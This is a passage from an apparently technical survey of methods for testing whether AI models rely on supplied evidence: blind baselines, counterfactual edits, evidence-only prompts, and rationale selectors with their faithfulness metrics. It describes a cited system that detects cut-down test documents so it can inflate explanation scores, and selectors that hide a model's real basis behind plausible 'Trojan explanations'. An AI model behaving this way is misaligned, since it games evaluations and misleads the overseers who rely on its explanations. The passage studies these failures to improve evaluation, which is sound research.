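The filter also skews the remaining set of questions. It keeps only questions on which every model's blind answer was wrong, so a model that relies on its first guess will do worse than chance. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. Gururangan and colleagues warned about this kind of filtering in 2018. If one deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a sign that a sentence is *not* a contradiction.

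Asadi and colleagues present the cleaned scores as a relative comparison between the filtered models, which should be redone when another model is added. They report that rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by 68.2% to 67.1%, but 428 questions remained, so each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, the change was due to a difference of two points among 514 questions. Neither change is good evidence that one model interprets images better than the other.

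### Evidence that a model does not need but still uses

A high blind score shows that a model did not need the evidence, but not that it ignores the evidence when it has it. A model that can label the claim about Queen from prior knowledge might still change its verdict if given a sentence that put the band's origin in Manchester. Finding out requires testing the model with altered evidence.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, combined both kinds of test. They asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of them about whether an X-ray shows a particular finding, such as pneumonia. Of their eight systems, five received the X-ray and the question, two language models received only the question, and an image classifier received only the X-ray. The team intervened on the images in three ways:

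- They swapped the X-ray for another patient's, with either the same or the opposite correct answer.
- They covered part of it with a black rectangle, either over the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding or over an equal area elsewhere.
- They removed it, or replaced it with random noise or a photograph of a cat.

MedGemma-27B-text, the better of the two language models, scored 55.3% without being given any X-rays. Of the five systems that were given the X-rays, two scored lower, and the best, Google's Gemma 4, scored 68.8%. On the 452 questions for which the finding was always present, MedGemma-27B-text scored 91.8%, 4.5 points above Gemma 4, but only because it nearly always answers "yes" to such questions. A program that always answers "yes" would score 100%. In a similar set of 80 cases, LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model that answers "yes" regardless of the image, outscored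 all three radiologists in the study.

To remove this effect, Lotfinia and colleagues used balanced accuracy, the average of a system's accuracy on cases with the finding and on cases without it. A system that always gives the same answer scores 50%. On the questions that require the image, the language model scored 53.0% and Gemma 4 scored 63.4%. In the first version of the audit, from June 2026, which covered nine systems, a text-only model came within 5.7 points of the best system with images. In the revised version, the gap in ordinary accuracy is about 14 points on the questions that both systems answered, which weakens the case that text alone is nearly enough.

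The open model Qwen3-VL-32B still gave 64.3% of its originally correct answers when it received no image. Its answers did depend on the X-rays, although this test alone might suggest that it mostly ignores them. The model changed 48.4% of its correct answers when the team replaced the X-ray with one that had the opposite correct answer, but only 25.7% when the replacement had the same correct answer. The 22.7-point difference measures how much its answers follow the finding, or other image features that tend to accompany it.

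This difference is zero for a system that answers from the question alone, as it was for LLaVA-Med-7B. It was also close to zero for Mistral-Small-4-119B, which changed 15.0% of its correct answers after an opposite-answer swap and 13.6% after a same-answer swap. Its answers varied with the image but did not follow the finding.

In the four systems whose answers followed the finding, covering the marked region changed between 6.3% and 33.5% of correct answers, and covering an equal area elsewhere changed fewer. The right figure is hard to determine because some findings are visible outside the marked region, and two radiologists who read the same altered images changed 38.4% and 13.3% of their own correct answers.

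The results without X-rays depended heavily on each system's default behaviour. When shown noise or the cat, Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and the medical model MedGemma-1.5-4B said "no" every time they answered a question about a finding, so their accuracy equalled the share of those answered questions for which "no" was correct. With no image, Gemma 4 declined to answer any questions about findings, so it had no blind score unless refusals count as errors. Counting refusals as errors would also lower the language model's score from 55.3% to 49.8%.

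A low blind score shows that the model needed something in the evidence, but that something may be irrelevant to the task. For example, the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals by a metal token on the scan would also have lost its accuracy without the X-rays.

### How much of the evidence's benefit a model recovers

The gap between full score and blind score can be small for two reasons. The evidence may have had little to add, or the model may have failed to find it in a long document. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, separates these by giving a model the same questions under four conditions:

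- *No evidence*: the question alone.
- *Full context*: the question with a long text that contains the evidence among other passages.
- *Retrieved evidence*: the question with a few passages that a search program selected from that text.
- *Isolated gold evidence*: the question with only the passages that annotators marked as necessary.

Write S_no for the score without evidence, S_oracle for the score with the isolated gold evidence, and S_c for the score under full context or retrieval. The share of the available benefit that the model recovers is

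(S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no).

Xia gives the example of two systems that have the same accuracy with the full context, 0.60, but blind scores of 0.10 and 0.50. The context raised the first system's score by 0.50 and the second's by only 0.10. If both would score 0.80 with the evidence in isolation, the first system recovers 0.50/0.70, or 71%, of the available benefit, and the second recovers 0.10/0.30, or 33%.

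The evaluation also needs the gold-evidence score, which is the system's score when it is given only the relevant evidence. Suppose two systems each gain 0.30 from the context, but the evidence alone would add 0.40 for the first and 0.80 for the second. The first system recovers 75% of the gain available from the evidence, and the second recovers about 38%.

If S_oracle equals S_no, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined. If S_oracle is lower than S_no, the ratio is meaningless. For example, a blind score of 0.70, a gold-evidence score of 0.60 and a full-context score of 0.50 give a ratio of 2, even though the full context lowered the model's score. Xia treats both cases as invalid. They can arise when a model already answers well from prior knowledge, or when the annotators marked too narrow a passage.

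Valid ratios can also fall below 0 or above 1. A value above 1 may mean that the full text contains useful material the annotators left out, while a value below 0 may mean that the extra text confused the model. Xia limits values to between 0 and 1 in summaries but also publishes the raw values.

This formula has the same form as the formula for *u*, the share of answers that a model draws from its evidence, and it is just as unreliable when S_no and S_oracle are close. Xia computes the ratio for groups of questions and averages only the valid ratios, so the average leaves out groups in which evidence did not help. This is why the protocol also calls for reporting the number of valid groups and the ordinary scores.

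Xia applied the protocol to five open models with up to 24 billion parameters. On artificial documents, the models gained less from evidence in a long text than from the same evidence in compact form. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, they did better with the full text than with the retrieved passages, probably in part because the search missed some of the necessary facts. The ratio describes how scores change across conditions, and Xia does not take it as proof of what caused any single answer.

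### Missing evidence and insufficient evidence

When a model has no evidence and may not rely on prior knowledge, it should decline or answer "not enough information". Empty evidence is an incomplete test of whether a model knows when to give that answer, because noticing that a document is missing is a different skill from judging that a document on the right subject doesn't settle the question.

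Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained classifiers to check scientific claims. In one version of the training data, every "not enough information" case had a fixed placeholder instead of evidence. Classifiers trained on this version identified such cases perfectly. But when they were given related but insufficient text, such as a sentence from the cited study that didn't bear on the claim, they never chose "not enough information". The result was the same for three language models with five training runs each.

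The placeholder-trained classifier gave the correct label an average probability of 1.3% on 54 human-checked cases with insufficient evidence. It had learned that a placeholder means "not enough information" and that any real text means there is enough for a verdict. Classifiers trained on unrelated passages recognised only 21.6% of the 54 cases, probably because they had learned to detect a change of subject. Training on a balanced mixture of five kinds of inadequate evidence raised the share recognised to 91.5%.

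The larger model Qwen2.5-7B recognised 96.3% of these cases without any special training, partly because it chose "not enough information" too often in general. After training with placeholders alone, it recognised 1.1%. A developer who used empty documents for both training and testing would have seen a perfect score.

Many current models answer questions even when the evidence is plainly absent. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026), eight of ten video models declined at most 15.8% of unanswerable questions when they received no video, although the prompt asked for an answer based only on the video. When there was a video, how often models declined depended on why the answer was missing. Most of the open models were least likely to decline when the relevant moment fell between frames and so left no visible trace.

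The newest models also do poorly when the evidence is insufficient. *EgoPass-Bench* (2026) uses video from a wearable camera, with questions about the wearer's movement and objects that may affect their passage. For 72 of the questions, the correct response is that the evidence is insufficient. GPT-6 Astra gave that response for three of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash for none, and the best model, Qwen3.8 Flash, for eight.

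A model could pass such a test by declining every question, so the test also needs matched questions with enough evidence. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests models on the same question about a road scene with and without the required evidence. Without it, models still answered between 30% and 71% of the time. Some also declined when the evidence was present, including InternVL3.5-8B in 13% of cases. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 55% of questions correctly with sufficient evidence, but it both did so and declined when the evidence was removed for only 17% of questions.

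Qiu and colleagues recommend that testers record how they made each "not enough information" case and report a separate score for each kind. They also advise choosing kinds that resemble those the system will encounter in use. A search tool often returns a page on the right subject that lacks the decisive fact, but rarely returns an empty page.

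## Testing a model with the evidence changed

A blind score shows how well a model can do without its evidence, but not whether it would change its answer if the evidence supported a different one. Testers check this with a *counterfactual edit*, a small change to the evidence that makes a different answer correct while the question stays the same. For example, a tester could change a contract's notice period from 30 days to 60 and ask the model again how long it is.

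### Making a counterfactual edit

The edit fails if a schedule at the back of the contract still gives 30 days, because a model that answers "30 days" may then have read the contract with care. Xu and colleagues faced this problem with scientific papers, where the same result can appear in both the text and a table. They made each edit in six steps:

1. Find the passage that settles the answer, and every nearby sentence that refers to it or depends on it.
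2. Classify the answer as a name, a number with its unit, a direction (such as "improves"), a yes or no, a comparison or a short list.
3. Choose a plausible new value of the same type, such as 2.4 points instead of 4.2. It must not be another name for the old answer.
4. Carry the change through all the sentences found in step 1, leaving the question, headings, citations and other paragraphs alone.
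5. Check that the answer has changed, that the edit stayed local, that nothing still supports the old answer and that no new contradiction has appeared. A verifier that reads only the edited document must also arrive at the new answer.
6. Have a person review the pair before any model answers it.

Once testing began, Xu and colleagues threw out ambiguous pairs instead of repairing them. Repairing a pair after seeing the models' answers could favour one model.

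Writing such edits used to require experts. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) advised dataset creators to write the edits themselves, because a program that could reliably make edits that change the right answer would usually need to be able to do the task already. Writing the edits took one to three minutes per example for most datasets.

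Language models can now write most of the edits. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to help build 6,913 pairs of original and edited cases. Three reviewers checked 400 randomly chosen pairs. The model had made the intended kind of edit in 389 pairs, and the recorded decision for the edited case was correct in 385. Zhang and colleagues corrected the errors they found, but a similar dataset without this review would contain some faulty edits.

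### Kinds of edit

The cases in this dataset come from contracts and eligibility rules. Each case has a rule that combines several conditions, and some evidence on each condition. The possible decisions are "yes", "no" and "insufficient evidence". Suppose a grant requires applicants to live in the city and have a job, and one sentence of an application reads "Mara lives in the city". The table shows the dataset's six kinds of edit and two controls applied to this invented sentence.

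| Operation | Edited sentence | Pairs in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | (deleted) | 203 |
| Reversal | Mara does not live in the city. | 127 |
| Replacement with another relevant fact | Mara lives in a village an hour away. | 157 |
| Replacement with something irrelevant | Mara plays the cello. | 177 |
| Weakening | Mara often stays in the city. | 154 |
| Strengthening | Mara has lived in the city without a break since 2019. | 160 |
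| Control: paraphrase | The city is where Mara lives. | 176 |
| Control: irrelevant insertion | Mara lives in the city. The city has two railway stations. | 205 |

If Mara has a job, reversing the sentence should change the decision from "yes" to "no", deleting it should change the decision to "insufficient evidence", and strengthening it should leave the decision at "yes".

Only 227 of the 978 edits in the test set, or 23%, changed the correct decision. In 495 cases the condition kept its status, which can happen when other evidence still supports it. In the remaining 256, the condition's status changed but the correct decision did not. For instance, if Mara has no job, the answer is "no" wherever she lives. A tester who expected a new answer after every edit would therefore mark some correct answers wrong.

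To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues worked out the correct decision separately for each edit. A language model judged the condition from all the edited evidence, without being told which operation had produced it or what result was expected. A program then applied the rule to that judgment.

Finding the decisive sentence is also hard, at least for small models. Zhang and colleagues showed Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B an original case and asked whether changing a particular sentence could change the decision. The model answered correctly for 60.1% of 207 sentences, while always answering "no" would have been correct for 58.9%. Training on edited pairs raised the model's score to 68.3%.

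The two controls should not change any answers. Xu and colleagues made their irrelevant insertions hard to dismiss by taking paragraphs from another paper on the same broad topic, matched for length and type of section. Controls can also show when greater sensitivity comes with more false alarms, which would otherwise go unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues trained a system to predict whether an edit changes the decision, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 90.8% on the six kinds of edit, against 87.7% for the best rival method. On the controls, however, it wrongly predicted a change 6.3 percentage points more often than that rival.

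### Three measures

Suppose a tester has *n* pairs of documents. For each pair, *a* is the answer that the original document supports and *b* the answer that the edited one supports. The model answers *x* from the original and *y* from the edited version. Three measures summarise the results:

Counterfactual accuracy = (pairs with *y* = *b*) / *n*

Answer retention = (pairs with *x* = *a* and *y* = *a*) / (pairs with *x* = *a*)

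Pair accuracy = (pairs with *x* = *a* and *y* = *b*) / *n*

Here are ten invented contracts, with notice periods in days:

| Pair | Original supports (*a*) | Model answers (*x*) | Edited version supports (*b*) | Model answers (*y*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 90 | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 6 | 30 | 30 | 14 | 30 |
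| 7 | 60 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| 8 | 30 | 30 | 45 | not stated |
| 9 | 90 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 14 | 30 | 90 | 30 |

The model answers correctly for eight of the ten original contracts, so its ordinary accuracy is 80%. It answers correctly for five of the ten edited contracts (pairs 1–4 and 9), so its counterfactual accuracy is 50%. It keeps three of its eight originally correct answers after the edit (pairs 5–7), so its answer retention is 3/8, or 37.5%. It gets both versions right in four of the ten pairs (1–4), so its pair accuracy is 40%.

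Pair accuracy is the strictest of the three, since the model gets no credit for pair 9, where it misread the original. Luck also helps less, because random guessing between two equally likely labels gets 50% of single documents right but only 25% of pairs. Some papers use the term differently. Xu and colleagues define "pair accuracy" as the average accuracy over the two members of a pair, which would be 65% here. A model that ignores its documents can score 50% on that version, but always scores zero if both answers must be right.

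Answer retention rates need careful comparison across models because each model's rate covers only the original questions it answered correctly. If one model answered eight originals correctly and another answered four, their rates are based on different sets of questions.

A model can stop giving the old answer without giving the new one. In pair 8, the model drops "30" but misses the 45 days in the edited contract. A model that answered "not stated" to every edited contract would score zero on both retention and counterfactual accuracy. Similarly, in one of Xu and colleagues' training experiments, adding edited documents to the training data lowered retention from 35.8% to 27.2%, but counterfactual accuracy also fell slightly, from 39.2% to 38.5%.

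With only two possible labels, a model that drops the old answer has to give the new one. If the model can also decline, choose a third label or write free text, it can drop the old answer without giving the new one.

### Change in the right direction

A simpler measure is how often the answer changes at all. In the example it changes in six of the ten pairs, but in pair 8 the new answer is wrong. This *undirected* change can also come from random variation or from a model's reaction to clumsy wording. *Directed* change counts only changes to the answer that the edited evidence supports. The distinction matters in the chest X-ray study by Lotfinia and colleagues, where one model changed about as many answers when the new X-ray had the same correct answer as when it had the opposite one.

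Deleting or corrupting the evidence tests only whether the answer changes, not whether it changes to the right one, unless the model can respond that the evidence is insufficient. A black image, for example, supports neither "yes" nor "no". Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, gave seven small models yes-or-no questions about medical images from three benchmarks. When they replaced each image with a random one from the same benchmark, 61.9% of the answers stayed the same, and the models' average confidence rose from 87% to 90%. Much of that agreement could be chance, because given how often the models said "yes" in each condition, two unrelated sets of answers would agree about half the time.

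Yes-or-no answers also hide smaller effects. Suppose that an edit lowers a model's probability of "yes" from 98% to 88%. The answer is still "yes", although the evidence clearly had some influence. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can measure the shift in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers:

shift = log-odds of the old answer on the original − log-odds of the old answer on the edited version.

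In Xu and colleagues' toy model, where prior knowledge contributes *p* and the document *v*, the shift is

(*p* + *v*) − (*p* − *v*) = 2*v*,

and prior knowledge cancels out. The answer flips only if *v* is larger than *p*, so a count of flips mixes the influence of the document with the strength of prior knowledge. Real models need not add the two so neatly, but a model that ignores its documents will always have a shift of zero.

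Wu and colleagues compared flips and shifts as ways to detect wrong answers. They removed, blackened, blurred or added noise to each image, recorded how the model responded, and trained a simple statistical predictor to identify errors from these responses. They scored the predictor by the probability that it gives a random wrong answer a higher risk score than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. It scored 0.538 when given only whether the answer stayed the same, and 0.711 when given the shift between the answers before and after the change. The gap is large, although the comparison somewhat favours shifts, which supplied seven numbers per question while flips supplied one.

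Shifts are better than flips for detecting when the evidence has only a weak influence, but flips matter more to someone who acts on the answer. If a lawyer's contract gives 60 days and the model says "30 days" with slightly less confidence, the lawyer still gets the wrong answer.

### Where the method came from

Much of the early work concerned whether one sentence follows from another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that classifiers labelled a pair "follows" whenever the two sentences shared their words. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies that the actor paid the judge. Swapping the two nouns in the first sentence changes the right answer while keeping the same words. To test for this shortcut, they built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer on half of them.

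The language model BERT scored 84% on the ordinary test for this task. On HANS, it scored at least 95% where the shortcut gave the right label but only 4–16% where the shortcut gave the wrong one, although guessing would have scored 50%. This was largely because the training data contained 2,158 examples that fitted the shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it. Success on one kind of edit also doesn't guarantee success on another. BERT made almost no mistakes after training on examples of every HANS template, but when McCoy and colleagues left out the template that pairs a passive sentence with its false active version, BERT scored 0% on that template.

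Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to revise captions in the SNLI dataset so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. One caption described a girl with a tennis ball in her left pocket. Once the mention of the pocket was removed, the hypothesis "A girl with a tennis ball in her pocket" no longer followed. BERT, trained on the full dataset, labeled 90.4% of the original pairs correctly, but only 54.3% of the pairs with revised captions. It scored 74.3% when workers revised the hypothesis instead.

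A classifier that saw only the hypotheses fell from 69.0% accuracy to 15.4% when the captions were revised. It couldn't see the revisions, so it repeated its original answers. Each hypothesis appeared with two revised captions, one for each of the other two labels, so a correct original answer became wrong for both, and a wrong one became right for one of the two. Repetition should therefore give 31% / 2 = 15.5%, almost exactly the measured score. BERT scored much higher than this after the edits, so it was using the captions, though far less than its original score suggested.

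Gardner and colleagues extended the method to ten datasets with what they called *contrast sets*, groups of small edits around one test item. They wrote the edits without consulting any model's answers, so as not to target one model's weaknesses. Their measure of consistency is pair accuracy extended to the whole group, with every member required to be right. These are four of their results:

| Task | Original items | Edited items | Whole group right |
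|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Statements about two photographs (NLVR2) | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Arithmetic on a passage (DROP, word-overlap score) | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
| Finding who or what a passage refers to (Quoref, word-overlap score) | 70.5% | 55.4% | 29.9% |

Harder questions explain some of the drop. When the researchers took the tests themselves, their scores hardly changed on film reviews but fell from 95.2% to 88.4% on Quoref. Some edits also changed the question, for example by replacing "shortest" with "longest", so the results do not measure sensitivity to evidence alone. Gardner and colleagues add that a contrast set can reveal failures, but a model that passes one might still fail on other small edits to the same items.

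The VitaminC dataset of Schuster and colleagues uses more natural edits, taken from Wikipedia revisions, to test whether a model's verdict on a claim follows small factual changes in the evidence. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) gave more recent models a related test, changing numbers in the claims and leaving the evidence alone. OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly labelled 76.2% of 260 true claims. Aarnes and Setty then made 213 of them false by inserting random numbers, and GPT-5 correctly labelled 89.2% of those. Even if all its original mistakes were among these 213 claims, it must have correctly changed its verdict on at least 60% of them. However, a model could reject some of the false numbers from prior knowledge, so this test is weaker proof that a model uses the evidence than one that edits the evidence. GPT-5 scored only 19.7% when hash signs replaced the digits, but it is debatable whether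 a claim with a hidden number is false.

For open questions, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues automated the edit in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). They selected questions whose answer is a name and replaced that name with another throughout the supporting passage. *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024) applies the method to Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries, and counts the substituted name as correct even when the model remembers the real one.

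A model can pass this test by copying a name of the right type, without understanding the passage. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) reports that Chen and colleagues found signs of this in 2022. When they altered some passages to remove support for any answer, models largely ignored the change and still returned a likely-looking name from the passages. Name swaps are therefore best combined with edits that keep the name but remove its support.

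Current models still fail harder versions of the test. Zhang and Li found this when they removed or reversed the biological data given to agents running Claude.

For images, a tester can replace the whole picture instead of editing it. VQA v2, a 2017 dataset, pairs each question with two similar photographs that have different answers. NaturalBench, from 2024, combines two photographs with two questions so that changing either the photograph or the question changes the answer. A model that ignores the photographs or the questions therefore cannot answer all four combinations correctly. Lotfinia and colleagues apply the same idea to medicine by swapping X-rays.

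## Requiring a model to answer from the evidence alone

Withholding or editing the evidence shows whether a model depends on it. Developers also try to create that dependence with an *evidence-only constraint*, which is meant to make the model answer only from the supplied evidence. They may instruct the model to do this in the prompt, hide most of the document from the part of the system that answers, or require a quotation with every answer. A model can formally satisfy any of these constraints while its answer comes from somewhere else.

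### Instructions

The simplest constraint is a line in the prompt such as "use only the passage". Nothing enforces this instruction, because it is just more input text, which the model processes with the same parameters that store its prior knowledge.

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, told 18 models to answer "using only the information provided in the context". Their 4,900 questions came with three kinds of altered context:

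- *Counterfactual* (1,000 questions): a passage with fabricated evidence for a wrong answer to a school science question. One passage claims that wood is magnetic, and the expected explanation of why a branch floats is then "wood is magnetic".
- *Unanswerable* (2,400): a passage on the right subject without the decisive fact. The prompt tells the model to answer "unknown" in such cases.
- *Inconsistent* (1,500): documents that support different answers. The prompt tells the model to answer "conflict".

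Without any passage, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly. With the counterfactual passages, it gave the answer the passage supported only 47.5% of the time, while people scored 95% on a subset. If GPT-4o had only repeated its remembered answers, it would have scored at most 3.7%, because only its original errors could match the new answers. It therefore followed many of the passages, but it departed from more than half of them despite the instruction.

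All 18 models also scored lower when the decisive facts were removed from the passages, making the questions unanswerable. The drops ranged from 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points, and Microsoft's Phi-3-medium fell the most, from 75.8% to 7.4%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models follow the same instruction.

An instruction can also lower accuracy when nothing is wrong with the evidence. When Ming and colleagues added the line about conflicts to questions with ordinary, consistent passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's fell from 85% to 83%. Reporting only the gain on altered passages would hide this drop.

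The wording of the constraint also matters. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) found that presenting the passage as a narrator's statement and asking for the narrator's opinion helped. For a contract, the prompt might read, "Bob says the notice period is 60 days. What is the notice period in Bob's opinion?" A remembered fact about contracts no longer answers the question, because it is now about what Bob said. Showing the model worked examples with counterfactual passages also helped. In the best case, the rate at which the model gave its remembered answer instead of the one in the edited passage fell from 35.2% to 3.0%, with almost no change in accuracy on unedited passages. That model is now several generations old, but the result shows that how closely a model appears to follow a passage can depend on how the tester phrases the constraint.

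In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5.2 judged moral situations shown in images and explained its reasoning. A judge model found at least one error, such as a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail, in 23% of the explanations. A strict prompt told GPT-5.2 to use only visible or stated information, separate observation from inference and admit uncertainty. It lowered the judged error rate only to 19%. With a paraphrase of the original prompt that added no constraint, the rate was 26%.

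These differences are too small to interpret. With only 50 scenarios per prompt, each rate has a standard error of about six points. (Neither 23% nor 19% is a whole number of scenarios out of 50, so the exact counts are also unclear.) The judging prompt also wrongly flagged 20% of the explanations that human reviewers had found clean, so a judged rate of about 20% could consist largely of false alarms. In that case, no prompt could have lowered it much. The experiment gives no evidence that strict wording prevents ungrounded reasoning, but it is too weak to show that it doesn't.

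### Hiding the rest of the document

A system's architecture can force it to answer from the evidence alone, which an instruction can't guarantee. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) split a classifier into two parts. A *selector* reads the whole text and picks out some of its words, and a *predictor* receives only those words. They used it to predict the ratings that beer reviewers gave for look, smell and palate. If a reviewer gave a beer five stars for look, a good selection would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

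Nobody told the selector which words to pick. Lei and colleagues trained both parts together to minimise, on average,

(prediction − rating)² + λ₁ · (words selected) + λ₂ · (switches between selected and unselected words).

The first term favours accurate predictions, the second short selections and the third unbroken phrases. The developer sets λ₁ and λ₂ to decide how much brevity and continuity matter. For the beer's appearance, the system selected 14% of the text, and 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences that human annotators had marked as describing it.

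Joint training is unstable, because the selector has to learn from randomly sampled selections. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoided this with a method called FRESH, which trains the parts one after another:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts and use it to score the importance of each word.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken phrase, up to a set length such as 20% of the text.
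3. Train a new classifier that only ever sees these extracts.

The importance scores don't have to explain the first classifier correctly, because the new classifier makes the final decision. Jain and colleagues call the extracts faithful "by construction", since the new classifier receives no other text from the document.

This provides a guarantee that an instruction can't. If the extract from a contract leaves out the payment clause, the predictor never receives that clause. But the guarantee covers only the document. The predictor still has what it learned in training and, in a question-answering or fact-checking task, the question or claim. Jain and colleagues built their predictors on BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia, so such a predictor might label the claim about Queen correctly whichever sentence the selector sent it.

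### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures of how well a selected passage accounts for a classifier's decision. Let *x* be the document, *r* the selected passage, and *x* \ *r* the document without that passage. Let *j* be the label that the classifier chose for the full document, and m(·)ⱼ the probability it gives to that label. Then

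sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ r)ⱼ

Confusingly, a good passage has a low sufficiency score, because the classifier is almost as confident with the passage alone as with the whole document. It has a high comprehensiveness score, because confidence drops when the passage is removed.

Suppose two models label the claim that Queen formed in London, and only Sentence 1 of the ten supplied sentences settles it. These invented figures are the probabilities they give to "supported":

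| Input | Model that reads | Model that remembers |
|---|---|---|
| All ten sentences | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Sentence 1 alone | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| The other nine sentences | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| **Sufficiency of Sentence 1** | 0.02 | 0 |
| **Comprehensiveness of Sentence 1** | 0.55 | 0 |

The model that answers from memory has a perfect sufficiency score even though it ignores Sentence 1, so sufficiency alone does not show that a model uses its evidence. Comprehensiveness distinguishes the two models because it measures the effect of removing the evidence. However, it would also be low for a model that relies on the text if another sentence repeated the decisive fact.

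DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of ranking words by their importance to one classifier on the fact-checking dataset FEVER. Words ranked by the classifier's attention weights, which determine how strongly it draws on each word's internal representation, had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, compared with 0.034 for randomly ranked words. Words ranked by LIME, which repeatedly alters the input and measures how the output changes, had 0.212. Highlighting words by attention would therefore have been almost no better than highlighting them at random for showing a reader which words mattered to the classifier.

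A developer can also inflate these scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) added a component that detected the test's cut-down documents, so that the system could respond differently to them. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, comprehensiveness rose from 0.13 to 0.61, while the score for the system's predictions stayed at 58.2.

DeYoung and colleagues did not apply the two measures to systems with a separate selector and predictor. They considered these systems inherently faithful because we know exactly which words the predictor received.

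### How a selector can smuggle in the label

Knowing which words the predictor saw does not reveal why the selector chose them. Consider a system that labels film reviews, with a selector that may pass on only one word:

| Review | Selector's own label | Word passed on | Predictor's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plot drags and the jokes are stale. | negative | The | negative |
| The cast shines and the jokes are fresh. | positive | and | positive |

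Both reviews contain "The" and "and", and neither word expresses an opinion. But if the selector and predictor train together, the selector can learn to send "The" for every negative review and "and" for every positive one, and the predictor can learn this code. The system would then label both reviews correctly, and the predictor would have received only the selected word, but the selector would have made the decision using the full review.

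Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call such a selection a "Trojan explanation". To test whether real systems allow one, they trained another classifier to guess a system's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, it guessed correctly 69.1% of the time for Lei and colleagues' design and 54.2% for FRESH, so training the parts separately may reduce how much the positions reveal. They still reveal something, because on news articles with four possible topics the classifier guessed FRESH's decision correctly 35.4% of the time, against 25% by chance.

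Jacovi and Goldberg also counted punctuation marks and capital letters in the selected text. These counts predicted the system's decisions better than the same counts from the full text did. Jacovi and Goldberg stress that neither experiment proves that a predictor uses such signals, because positive and negative reviews might have their most telling phrases in different places. But the architecture does not prevent a predictor from using these signals.

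A selector can choose plausible evidence that hides the real basis for a model's answer. In an example from Jacovi and Goldberg, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and has also learned from human highlights that people don't give a country's name as a reason. It infers "negative" from "Iran" but sends the predictor only the word "disappointed". The predictor then labels the review negative, which looks to a reader like an understandable mistake about one word. But changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" in the review would change the label, although neither word is in the selection. A fact-checking system could hide its use of prior knowledge in the same way, if its selector used that knowledge to judge a claim true and then chose a sentence that would make the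 predictor answer "supported".

Their remedy reverses the order, so the predictor labels the full text first. The selector then looks for words that support this label, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same label from those words alone. This avoids the loss of accuracy that often comes with hiding text. In the results Jacovi and Goldberg collected, FRESH made 50% more errors than a comparable full-text classifier on news topics and about 15% more on film reviews, but no more on MultiRC, a reading test.

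But in the reversed design, the label comes from the full text and the selected words only support it afterwards, so the model no longer has to answer from the evidence alone. The final check tests whether the selected words are enough to produce the label, and a model that relies on prior knowledge would pass it with almost any passage.

### Quote, cite or decline

A language model that writes its own answers can also select the evidence for them. The developer requires it to quote or cite the passage that supports each answer, and to decline to answer if there is none. A reader can then check a quotation without access to the model.

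*EVIDIAL* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) examines how often correct answers have such support. It uses conversations, mostly interviews, with people who may have depression. A model must decide whether the person has a given symptom, such as disturbed sleep. The reference labels come from clinical questionnaires, so a label can be right even if the conversation never touches on the symptom. *EVIDIAL* therefore adds a second label to each pair of conversation and symptom, which records whether the evidence in the text is absent, partial, conflicting or sufficient. A statement counts as evidence only if it concerns the right person and the right period, so "My mother can't sleep at all" is not evidence about the participant's own sleep.

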